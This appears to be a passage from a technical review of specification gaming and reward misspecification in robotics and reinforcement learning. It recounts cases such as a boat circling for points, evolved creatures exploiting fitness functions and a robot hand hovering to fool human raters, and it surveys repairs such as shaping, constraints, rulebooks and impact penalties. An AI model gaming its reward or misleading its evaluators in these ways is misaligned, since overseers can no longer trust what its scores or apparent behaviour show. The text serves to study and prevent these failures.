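An agent rewarded only for getting closer to a goal can earn more by riding in loops than by arriving. Suppose it earns 1 point for every metre closer, and the goal is 100 metres away. Riding straight to the goal earns 100 points. A loop that goes 30 metres closer and then 30 metres back earns 30 points, so four loops earn 120. If the designer also subtracts 1 point for every metre of retreat, each loop earns zero points overall. This is a simple form of potential-based shaping, in which the rewards for progress cancel out around a loop.

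OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the same kind of loop in a video game, CoastRunners. Players understand that the aim is to finish a boat race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used the score as the reward. The trained agent steered its boat in circles in a lagoon, knocking over three targets just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

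OpenAI's researchers used the game's own score as the reward because they assumed it reflected progress in the race. They did not add the targets to help the boat learn, although Krakovna and colleagues describe them as a shaping reward. An engineer makes the same kind of mistake by training a robot on a convenient benchmark score without checking what else could raise it. In its post, OpenAI does not report a corrected reward. It suggests learning from human demonstrations, asking people to rate the boat's performance, or training on many similar games, and warns that these methods may have faults of their own.

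Dharna and colleagues point out that the boat probably would not have gone in circles if the course had lacked a lagoon or the targets had been elsewhere. A designer therefore cannot judge a reward by its formula alone.

### Edits that opened new loopholes

In evolutionary robotics, an algorithm breeds robot bodies or controllers and keeps those that score best on an objective called the fitness function. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases from this field, including two in which designers changed a faulty fitness function.

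In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could move across the ground. He scored each one by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or a snake-like motion, but the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and they fell over. Some added a somersault to travel further. A tall body starts with stored energy, which it converts into speed by falling. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before he began to reward motion. He could keep the same speed measure because a creature that had already fallen had no stored energy left to exploit.

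Krcah later tried to evolve creatures that jumped as high as possible. His first fitness function was the greatest height that the creature's centre of gravity reached. This mostly produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally the best scorer was a tall tower that never moved. To exclude towers, Krcah instead measured the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground.

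The next creatures were still very tall and scored almost ten times higher. Each had a few heavy blocks on top of a long, thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air. This counted as an enormous jump because the foot had been the lowest block at the start.

The edit fixed the failure that Krcah knew about but created a new one. The second failure looked like a breakthrough from its score alone, and he discovered the trick only by watching the creatures move. A better measure might have been the height of the body's lowest part at each moment. This would probably have excluded both failures, since a tower and a toppling pole each keep some part on or near the ground.

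Dharna and colleagues recount a longer series of repairs in a simulated game of hide-and-seek with movable walls, boxes and ramps. In the earliest version, the playing area had no boundary, and the hiders picked up a wall and ran away indefinitely, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it. Because they made both changes together, it is unclear whether the penalty alone would have worked.

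After many rounds of ordinary play, the seekers learned to stand on a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders learned to push ramps through the outer wall at a particular angle to keep the seekers from using them. The written goals of hiding and finding stayed the same throughout, so changing the penalty for straying would not have prevented either trick.

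### Rewards learned from human judgement

Designers can also try to learn the formula from people instead of writing it themselves. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method developed with DeepMind. A person watches two short clips of a robot's behaviour and chooses the better one. The algorithm fits a reward function that explains these choices, trains the robot on it, and then shows the person new pairs of clips where its prediction is most uncertain. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour to make. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but it produced a less elegant backflip.

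The same method failed when a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object. The evaluators saw the scene from a single viewpoint, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. Nobody had written the reward, so it had no faulty clause to find. It was learned from the evaluators' judgments, and because they had approved clips that looked like grasping, it favoured the appearance of a grasp.

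The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for the evaluators to judge. They did not change the learning method. Poor perception is one of the four faults that can spoil a robot's behaviour, but here the problem began with the evaluators' perception rather than the robot's. OpenAI does not report how often the hand misled the evaluators before or after the change.

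A learned reward can also fail when the robot behaves in ways that people haven't judged. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) cites an earlier experiment on Atari games in which researchers stopped updating the learned reward but kept training agents on it. The agents eventually scored well on the learned reward but poorly on the real one. In Pong, an agent with a learned reward hit the ball back and forth without trying to win the point.

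Krakovna and colleagues note that further feedback can correct such exploits. OpenAI already collected new judgements during training, so people could mark down a new exploit, but only if they recognised it. Evaluators did not recognise the hovering hand exploit even while they were still giving feedback, so more comparisons from the same viewpoint might have strengthened the mistake.

### Faults outside the objective

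Some cases in the same collections do not involve a bad objective. Lehman and colleagues describe an attempt in 1997 to evolve control software for stopping aircraft on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable, and the software adjusts the pressure on two drums to slow it down. Lower forces on the aircraft and pilot earned a better score, which was reasonable. But the algorithm produced solutions with forces so large that they overflowed the computer's number format and registered as zero, so a landing that would have destroyed the aircraft received a perfect score.

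Increasing the penalty on force would not have helped, because the simulator registered no force to penalise. Similarly, the coffee-carrying arm's camera did not detect the glass jug.

Cheney and colleagues evolved soft-bodied robots in simulation, an experiment that Lehman and colleagues also recount. To save computing time, the simulator took larger time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The algorithm evolved tiny bodies whose lowest cells sank into the ground between one step and the next. The simulator corrected this by pushing the cells upwards, and the robots used these pushes to vibrate their way across the floor. The researchers changed the simulator by increasing the damping on contact with the ground and altering how it chose its time step, and they restricted the permitted designs by setting a larger minimum body size.

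The simulated humanoid that Dharna and colleagues describe is harder to classify. The standard task is to walk forward as fast as possible, and a trial ends if the torso drops below a certain height. This rule saves computing time and makes learning easier. Batra and colleagues removed it to see what other gaits their algorithm would find. The algorithm searched for a variety of gaits, including ones in which the feet rarely touched the ground. The humanoid immediately fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air.

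This result was a discovery for Batra and colleagues, who were exploring, but it would be a failure for an engineer who wanted a walking robot. It would also show that the height rule had been excluding unwanted movement as well as saving time. Deleting a constraint also edits the cost function, and the engineer may not know everything the constraint prevented.

The designer's purpose also matters in the case of a robot arm that had to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. The researchers disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to push the box clumsily. Instead, the algorithm swept the gripper into the box so hard that the fingers opened and closed around it. This achieved the written goal and surprised the researchers, but did them no harm. If someone had locked the gripper for safety, the same movement would have broken a constraint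 that nobody had written down.

### How representative the cases are

Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming by April 2020. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, not all about faulty objectives. Dharna and colleagues present 26, including 16 new first-hand accounts. The collections overlap, so adding these numbers would count some examples more than once. The boat and the hovering hand, for example, appear in both Krakovna and colleagues' article and Dharna and colleagues' collection.

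None of the collections gives a failure rate. Calculating one would require knowing how many objectives engineers had written, including those that worked and those that failed unnoticed. The editors also chose cases because they were surprising. Lehman and colleagues believe that a gap between the intended and actual fitness functions is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises researchers. They have a lot of experience in the field, but this is an impression rather than a measurement.

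Selective reporting probably distorts the kinds of failure recorded as well as the number. A boat that circles in flames is easier to notice and more interesting to describe than a warehouse robot that takes slightly worse routes because one weight is 10% too low, though errors like the robot's may be more common. Researchers also catch many of the published failures during development, so the collections are little help in estimating how often faulty objectives get through testing and into working robots.

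### A vehicle recall

Regulators' records may provide evidence about robots in use, but they mostly describe behaviour, not the software that produces it. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Tesla said that an October 2020 update introduced a "rolling stop" function for drivers testing its Full Self-Driving (Beta) software. The function let a car pass through an all-way-stop intersection at up to 5.6 miles per hour without stopping if certain conditions held, according to the filing as quoted by The EV Report, a trade publication.

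Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022 and then decided to disable the "rolling stop" function. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles (NHTSA, 2022). Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* told owners that a new software version would arrive over the air from early February. The company reported that it knew of no crashes connected with the function. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, insisted that there had been no safety issues (Claims Journal, *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs*, 2022).

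The filing describes the function as designed to let cars roll through, so the cars did what Tesla's engineers intended, and their behaviour was not specification gaming. The recall also doesn't show that Tesla edited a cost function. From the public description, the rolling stop could have been a fixed rule, a speed limit or a term in an objective. The case is better evidence that a manufacturer and a regulator can want different things from the same car. The regulator would still have objected if Tesla's planner had optimised the company's intended objective perfectly.

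### A controlled test with nine faulty proxies

A case report usually describes a single system, so it cannot show how a failure depends on the strength of the planner. To test this, Pan and colleagues wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four existing simulations and paired each proxy with a true reward representing the intended objective. They trained policies only on the proxy and scored them on the true reward.

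In the traffic simulation, a policy controls the acceleration of a few cars, while the other cars follow a standard model of human driving. In the epidemic simulation, the policy raises, lowers or maintains the level of social-distancing rules each day. The glucose policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, using a noisy glucose reading every five minutes. The last simulation is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river.

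Pan and colleagues divide faulty proxies into three kinds. A misweighted proxy includes the right considerations but gives at least one the wrong importance. An ontologically misspecified proxy uses different considerations to capture the same concept, such as average speed in place of journey time. A proxy with the wrong scope measures the right thing in only part of the relevant area, as when a city monitors congestion only on motorways and pushes traffic onto local streets.

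| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | Kind | True reward fell with larger networks? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty on acceleration too small | Misweighted | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty on lane changes too small | Misweighted | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed replaces commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
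| Epidemic | Penalty on health costs too small | Misweighted | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighted | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces expected cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The main test varied the size of the policy's neural networks. The largest had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulation. Larger networks led to a lower true reward with five of the nine proxies. With four of those, the true reward dropped sharply at a particular size and the policy's behaviour changed qualitatively. Pan and colleagues call these changes phase transitions.

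Only one of the four misweighted proxies caused a fall, compared with three of the four ontological ones. The sample is much too small to show that wrong weights are safer than wrong features, and the result depends on how wrong the researchers chose to make each weight. Pan and colleagues wrote these proxies to be wrong, so the overall figure of five in nine is not an estimate of how often engineers' objectives fail. An engineer tries to write a good objective and usually corrects the failures that show up in testing.

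The clearest sudden shift occurred in a task where cars join a motorway from a slip road. The intended objective included a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Policies with small networks merged and slightly slowed the other traffic, whereas those with larger networks stopped their own cars on the slip road and never merged. The motorway traffic no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose even though the stopped cars made no progress.

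The proxy, average speed, can be higher when a car stops instead of merging. With nine cars on the motorway and a tenth waiting to join, the average is 26 metres per second if the tenth merges and everyone then drives at 26. If it stops and the other nine drive at 30, the average is 27, even though one passenger never arrives. The small networks, like the weak delivery planner, did better because they did not find the behaviour that the written objective overvalued.

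In practice, an engineer would get little warning from results on small networks. If a policy merges sensibly at each of the first few sizes, the engineer would naturally expect the next size to merge a little better. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from trends is not enough to catch such failures.

In two of the five cases, whether the larger policy did worse depends on whose intentions count. The larger epidemic policy imposed restrictions earlier, which kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It scored badly because the true reward also included a political penalty for imposing them before the public could see signs of an outbreak. Someone who cared only about health and the economy would have preferred the larger policy.

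The glucose result is similar. The proxy rewarded low medical risk, and larger policies did reduce the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. But they also used more insulin, and the true reward was based on the expected cost to a patient who might struggle to pay. Pan and colleagues assumed $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, so avoiding one visit would pay for about 4,200 extra units. The larger policies used enough extra insulin to make treatment more expensive overall, though a doctor might consider the lower risk worth the cost.

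Network size is also an imperfect measure of capability, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, so they tried three others. In traffic, they varied how coarsely the policy's chosen acceleration was rounded. Finer rounding left the proxy reward roughly the same but lowered the true reward. In the epidemic simulation, they increased the rate of random testing, which gave the policy better information. The proxy reward again stayed about the same, while the true reward fell slightly.

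The remaining test varied the training time of a Riverraid policy whose proxy reward gave too little weight to smooth movement. The proxy and true rewards rose together at first, but with more training the true reward fell while the proxy reward kept rising. Karwowski and colleagues explain this pattern geometrically. The summary of the nine proxies nevertheless lists this one as harmless, probably because it is based mainly on network size. If the longer training counts, six of the nine proxies were harmful under some condition.

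The other Riverraid proxy shows that a wrong objective can be harmless in practice. It rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. The true reward was the game's score, which includes points for destroying enemies. Larger networks flew more skilfully and shot less, but they survived so much longer that they gained points by passing checkpoints. Some policies, however, found a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game carried on, which let them survive without shooting.

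Pan and colleagues found that specification gaming occurred even when the proxy and true rewards were strongly correlated. They ran policies 30 times and calculated the correlation between the two rewards, comparing policies from the first 1% of training with those that achieved the highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower for the trained policies, but usually still high. Among the cases they tested, it was negative only in the merging task with speed in place of commuting time. A high correlation on a robot's ordinary behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a planner can safely optimise the proxy.

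### Detecting a bad policy without the true reward

Outside an experiment, nobody has a true reward to check a policy against. Pan and colleagues therefore tested whether a program could identify bad policies by comparing them with a reference policy that people had judged acceptable. They used 74 policies from the traffic and epidemic simulations, which later experiments on repairing rewards reuse. After leaving out ambiguous policies, one of the researchers labelled 38 as problematic and the rest as acceptable.

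Each detector ran the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, calculated how much its action probabilities differed from those of the reference policy in the same situation. Two detectors averaged these differences over the whole run, using different formulas. Another took their range, which is more sensitive to a policy that behaves normally most of the time but very differently at a few moments.

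Pan and colleagues measured success as the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would achieve 50%. Both averaging detectors scored 88.9% on the traffic task that penalized lane changes too little, but only 45.2% and 59.5% on the epidemic task, where the range detector scored 88.1%. The range detector fell to 57.1% on the traffic task that measured speed only near the merge, where the averaging detectors scored 74.6%.

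Each detector therefore performed close to chance on at least one task. An engineer with a new robot would not know in advance which detector to trust, because that depends on how the robot fails. A large difference from the reference policy could also mean that the new policy does the task better. In the merging simulation, for example, such a detector can flag that a car has stopped where the reference policy would have driven on, but someone still has to decide whether stopping was a mistake.

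## What theory says about editing a cost function

An engineer who finds a broken vase on the delivery robot's route will probably add a penalty for breaking vases. Any penalty above 4 makes the planner switch to route B, which has zero regret, so the penalty does not have to be accurate.

A fourth route, D, is 12 m long and runs over a power cable. The written cost omits cable damage, which has an intended cost of 25.

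| Route | Original written cost | Written cost with a vase penalty of 20 | Intended cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10 m, breaks a vase | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| B: 14 m | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| C: 11 m, including 3 m of carpet | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| D: 12 m, damages a cable | 12 | 12 | 37 |

With the penalty in place, the planner picks D. The engineer valued the vase correctly, but the edit made the outcome worse, raising regret to 37 − 14 = 23. D's written cost was already too low before the edit, but the planner didn't pick D because A's written cost was even lower. The edit removed an error of 20 but left an error of 25, and the worst-case bound on regret depends on the largest remaining error.

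Repeated edits eventually work if the written cost is never higher than the intended cost and the engineer corrects the cost of each route the robot takes. Once the planner picks a route whose written cost is right, that route is the best one available, because every other route has a written cost at least as high and an intended cost no lower than its written cost. The delivery robot needs two corrections, one for the vase and one for the cable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* argues that over-optimistic rewards cover most of the cases Krakovna and colleagues collected, so the assumption that written costs are never too high is often reasonable. But a robot with millions of possible trajectories could need a great many corrections, and outside a simulator the robot may break something before each one.

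Engineers can make fewer corrections by choosing a feature that carries over to new situations. The engineer could ban the robot from route A's corridor instead of penalising broken vases. If D is closed, both edits lead to B. Then someone moves the vase onto route B. With the penalty, A costs 10 and B costs 34, so the robot correctly takes A. With the ban, the robot takes B, breaks the vase and has a regret of 34 − 10 = 24. However, the ban works even if the robot cannot detect vases.

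### Edits that leave the best plan unchanged

Adding the same amount to every route's cost makes no difference to the planner's choice. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe a more useful kind of addition with the same property. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the robot takes action a and moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

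F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Any policy that is best with this extra reward is also best without it, and vice versa.

The course notes *Reward Shaping* show that the same formula works for costs. Let Φ be the straight-line distance left to the destination, which is 10 m at the start. Without discounting, a metre travelled directly towards the destination now costs 1 − 1 = 0, and a metre directly away costs 1 + 1 = 2. Over a whole route, the potentials of the intermediate positions cancel, leaving Φ(end) − Φ(start) = −10. The original written costs of A, B, C and D therefore fall from 10, 14, 17 and 12 to 0, 4, 7 and 2. The robot gets more guidance at every step, but A still has the lowest cost, so the robot still breaks the vase.

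Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, sets out the proof for environments with random outcomes. Let Q(s, a) be the highest expected total reward available after taking action a in state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the total into the next reward R and whatever follows:

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where E means the expected value and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

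Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max(Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation for the problem with the extra reward, and Q − Φ solves it. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in state s, subtracting it doesn't change which action is best. Klassen adds that the value of every policy shifts by the same Φ(s), so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. Without discounting, the proof also requires every policy to eventually reach a final state where rewards stop.

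Ng and colleagues also prove that an extra reward without this form changes the best policy in at least one environment. It may still be harmless in the engineer's own environment, but the engineer would have to check.

Designers can also use potentials to reward sub-goals safely. In one experiment Klassen describes, an agent in a grid must collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential rises by a fixed amount with each flag collected, so the agent earns nothing by staying at a flag. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes an agent that never left its instrumental goal. A potential-based reward would not trap the agent there. If the designer gave the instrumental goal a positive potential, staying there would earn the agent γΦ − Φ per step, which is never more than zero.

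An ideal potential would equal the best total reward available from each state, and learning would be easy because the agent would only have to look one step ahead. Knox and colleagues warn that shaping without a guarantee that the best policy stays the same may speed up learning while lowering the best performance the robot can reach, without the designer noticing. They recommend defining the true reward and the shaping reward separately and reporting both.

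Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best, so it cannot repair a wrong objective. It can help a robot whose search is stuck, but if the best policy breaks the vase, that policy will still be the best one after shaping. Engineers can therefore use shaping as a rough test. If it fixes the behaviour, the search was probably at fault.

Shaping can change the plan chosen by a planner that looks only a few steps ahead, because its candidate plans end in different states. The potentials of the intermediate states cancel, leaving the potential of each plan's last state as an estimate of the remaining cost. This could get an arm out from behind a cereal box if the potential accounts for the route around the box.

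### Penalties, constraints and ranked rules

An edit repairs a wrong objective only if it changes how the planner ranks some pair of plans. A penalty does this by adding to a plan's cost. With a vase penalty of 20, the robot will still break the vase if the only alternative is a 40 m detour, because the plan that breaks the vase has a total cost of 30, less than the detour's 40. A hard constraint against breaking vases would make the robot take the detour, but if there were no detour, the planner would have no plan. This is more dangerous for a car approaching an obstacle at speed than for a stationary delivery robot, which can wait for help.

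In reinforcement learning, constraints often take the form of a constrained decision process, in which the algorithm maximises expected reward while keeping the expected total of some other quantity below a limit. Because the limit applies to an average, a policy can satisfy it and still include routes that break vases. Suppose the robot may break at most 0.1 vases per delivery on average, and route D is closed. The best policy takes A one time in ten and B the rest, which uses the whole allowance of broken vases and lowers the average written cost from 14 to 13.6, a saving of 0.4 metres per delivery.

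A safety filter works outside the cost function, checking each command before it reaches the motors and replacing any that could lead to a forbidden state. If its model and sensors are accurate and a safe command is always available, it keeps the robot out of those states however bad the cost function is. But if the filter's model assumes an empty mug, the filter will pass commands that make a full one hit the shelf. The planner may also keep sending commands that the filter replaces, instead of choosing a better plan, because its objective is unchanged.

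Constraints don't cover things that nobody lists. A constraint against breaking vases still leaves D as the lowest-cost route, just as the penalty did. *Correlated Proxies* argues more generally that constrained reinforcement learning moves the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints and weights.

Ranking rules by priority is one way to handle conflicts between requirements. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method used for self-driving cars at nuTonomy. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it, with zero meaning full compliance. A rulebook is a set of these rules with an order of priority, which may leave some pairs unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-priority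 rule that x violates less.

No outcome is infeasible under this system, so the car can always choose the least bad one. Censi and colleagues therefore consider what happens when the car has to break a rule. A speed rule that scores 0 below 45 km/h and 1 above it gives a speeding car no reason to slow down unless it can avoid speeding altogether. They suggest measuring how long the car is over the limit, possibly multiplied by how much it is over. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

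Reordering the rules can drastically change the plan. In one test, Censi and colleagues suddenly added two virtual vehicles to the planner's input, about 12 m ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s and too close for it to stop. With a single rule against collisions, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the swerve gave it more room to brake. When they ranked avoiding collisions that were the car's fault above avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way. This ranking protects the manufacturer from blame but leads to a collision at higher speed. Censi and colleagues argue that national regulations, developed after public discussion, should settle priorities about safety and liability.

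A strict ranking also rules out trade-offs. If staying off carpet ranks above shortening the route, the delivery robot will travel an extra kilometre to avoid a centimetre of carpet. Designers can give two rules equal rank and combine them in a weighted sum, but then they have to choose weights again.

Censi and colleagues call adding a rule "potentially destructive". Their guarantee that a new rule preserves every existing strict preference applies only if the rule ranks below all the others. Suppose the delivery robot ranks vases first, then carpet, then distance. A cable rule at the bottom would not affect the choice between B and D, because D is shorter and distance ranks higher. To make the robot choose B, the engineer has to put the cable rule above distance, which reverses the existing preference for D. An edit that preserves every earlier preference can only settle cases that the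 earlier rules left open, so, as with potential-based shaping, it cannot correct a wrong preference.

Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including "do not scare farm animals". nuTonomy's production code had about 15 at the time. Even a list of 200 would leave out anything its writers didn't think to include.

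### Penalising changes in general

Designers can try to penalise side effects in general instead of listing vases, cables and everything else the robot should leave alone. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, optimisation drives attributes omitted from the proxy to their minimum. If the robot instead kept every omitted attribute exactly as it found it, and the proxy scored the listed ones correctly, any gain in the proxy would be an equal gain in the person's utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is difficult because the robot would have to protect a large set of attributes that nobody has identified.

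Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, approaches this by penalising a loss of options. It compares the current state s with a baseline state b, such as the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing:

penalty = average over all states x of max(0, R(b, x) − R(s, x))

Here R(s, x) measures how easily the robot can reach state x from state s, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (easy). Suppose the delivery robot's state records only its position, whether the vase is intact and whether the cable is intact, and ignore travel time. Breaking the vase makes half of all states unreachable, so A's penalty at the end of the delivery is 0.5. Damaging the cable has the same effect, so D's penalty is also 0.5, while B and C have none. With a weight above 8 on this penalty, the planner picks B, even though nobody wrote a rule about cables.

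The measure does not distinguish valuable objects from worthless ones. If the state also records whether a dead leaf is intact, crushing the leaf halves the number of reachable states, just as breaking the vase does. If the state doesn't record the cable's condition, damaging the cable carries no penalty. Designers therefore still have to decide what the state records.

Attainable utility preservation, proposed by Alexander Turner and colleagues, replaces reachable states with a set of N auxiliary goals. For each goal i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be how well the robot could achieve that goal after taking action a in state s. The penalty for an action is

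(1/N) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

where the sum runs over the auxiliary goals. The robot pays for gaining abilities as well as losing them, so the penalty also discourages it from accumulating power it doesn't need. It may equally discourage a useful action, such as picking up a key that the task requires. The auxiliary goals do not have to match what people want, but breaking something that affects none of them is free.

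The choice of baseline causes further problems for this family of penalties. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot may try to stop other people from making irreversible changes, such as eating food. If the baseline is a world in which the robot never acted, and the penalty counts every difference, the robot can reduce its penalty by undoing its good work. For example, it could rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward and put the vase back on the belt. Turner's formula removes this incentive by comparing each action with doing nothing from the current state. However, a penalty that measures effects only one step ahead can miss damage that appears later.

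### Staying close to a known policy

A designer may know an acceptable way of doing the task without knowing everything that makes it acceptable. If people have always sent the delivery robot along B or C, keeping it near that behaviour rules out A and D without anyone having to mention vases or cables. *Correlated Proxies* turns this idea into a definition and a guarantee.

In the paper, a proxy is r-correlated if its reward has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Unlike the strict definition of hackability, this definition of a proxy allows it to misrank many pairs of policies. In the merging simulation, for example, average speed is a correlated proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when cars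 drive as people usually do.

Let T(π) and P(π) be a policy's average true and proxy rewards, and let σ_T and σ_P be the standard deviations of those rewards under the reference policy π₀. The main theorem is

[T(π) − T(π₀)] ÷ σ_T ≥ (1/r) × {[P(π) − P(π₀)] ÷ σ_P − √((1 − r²) × χ²)}

The last term measures how far the new policy's visit counts μ have moved from the reference policy's counts μ₀, with both scaled to sum to 1:

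χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² ÷ μ₀(s, a) − 1

If the right side of the theorem is above zero, the true reward must have improved. The designer can therefore maximise P(π) − λ√χ², where λ = σ_P√(1 − r²), so a better proxy, with a higher r, needs a smaller penalty.

The penalty grows as the new policy favors routes that the reference policy rarely takes. If each complete route counts as a single action, always taking a route that the reference policy takes half the time gives χ² = 1/0.5 − 1 = 1. With r = 0.9, the proxy reward must then improve by more than 0.44 standard deviations to guarantee a true improvement. For a route that the reference policy takes once in a hundred deliveries, χ² is 99 and the required improvement is 4.3 standard deviations. If the reference policy never takes the route, χ² is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

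Language-model training commonly uses a different penalty that compares the probabilities of actions in each state, but small differences in action can add up over longer tasks. In the glucose simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Penalising visit counts detects this because it measures which states the policy reaches.

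*Correlated Proxies* tested both penalties on a small gridworld, a language model and three of Pan and colleagues' simulations, but it could not separate the two penalties for the language model. In the glucose test, patient health is the true reward and the cost of insulin dominates the proxy, the reverse of Pan and colleagues' version. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs; higher is better.

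| Training method | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with a χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy with a χ² penalty on visit counts | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The visit-count penalty prevented the collapse in all three simulations. In the traffic and glucose simulations, it also closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. In the epidemic simulation it closed only 11%, perhaps because the best policies there are very different from the reference policy.

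These results use the best penalty weight found for each method, which the experimenters could identify only because they knew the true reward. The theorem suggests a weight, but calculating it requires r, the proxy's correlation with the true reward, which is unknown in practice. Visit counts are also hard to calculate, so the method trains a second neural network to estimate how the two policies' visits differ.

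*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* points out that the reference policy must also be good enough to be worth staying near. A delivery robot kept close to a reference policy that uses routes B and C will avoid the cable on D, but it will also avoid a new 9 m route that is safe. If someone moves the vase onto B, the reference policy is no longer good enough.

### Changing the objective over time

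Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a person who can replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off, so that no single edit has to hold up however long the robot keeps optimising. In the worst case, frequent updates don't help, because the robot could destroy a great deal of something the proxy leaves out, for a tiny gain in the proxy, before the person reacts. The safest choice is then to switch the robot off immediately.

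A robot is efficient if it reduces an attribute missing from its proxy objective only to free resources for one the proxy lists. An attribute's sensitivity is the extra utility from increasing it slightly, divided by the resources this uses. If an efficient robot's proxy lists the attributes with the highest sensitivities and values them correctly, any sufficiently small improvement in the proxy also improves the person's utility, because the robot moves resources from where they do less good to where they do more. The gain grows in proportion to the size of the change, while the error from ignoring changes in sensitivity grows with its square, so the gain is larger for small enough changes.

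In the content-recommendation example, suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total utility of 16. The limit applies to the sum of the attributes' squares, so each attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its value. Revenue and quality therefore have the highest sensitivities and belong in the first proxy. If the system raises these two equally, and takes equally from the others, all four attributes reach 5 and utility reaches its maximum of 20. A person who stops the system there keeps the whole gain. If nobody intervenes, utility falls to about 14.1.

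Updating the proxy this way does not guarantee the best outcome, because progress can stall when too many attributes are equally sensitive. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that combining updates with impact avoidance prevents this. At each interval, the person lists the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds everything else constant. Utility then converges to its maximum if the utility function is concave and the limit on resources is convex, which broadly means that returns diminish and trade-offs get steeper.

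These guarantees require the person to know which attributes matter most at each moment and to update the proxy before the robot leaves the region where the current one is safe. The robot must also not interfere with the updates. A recommendation system that shifts gradually might leave enough time, but a vase breaks in an instant. To prevent sudden damage like that, someone has to update the objective before the robot moves, using a simulation or a preview of its plan.

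### What no reward can express

Some intentions can't be captured by changing weights or adding terms in a standard reward. The standard kind, called a Markov reward, depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers tasks specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. It proves that each type includes some tasks that no Markov reward can express.

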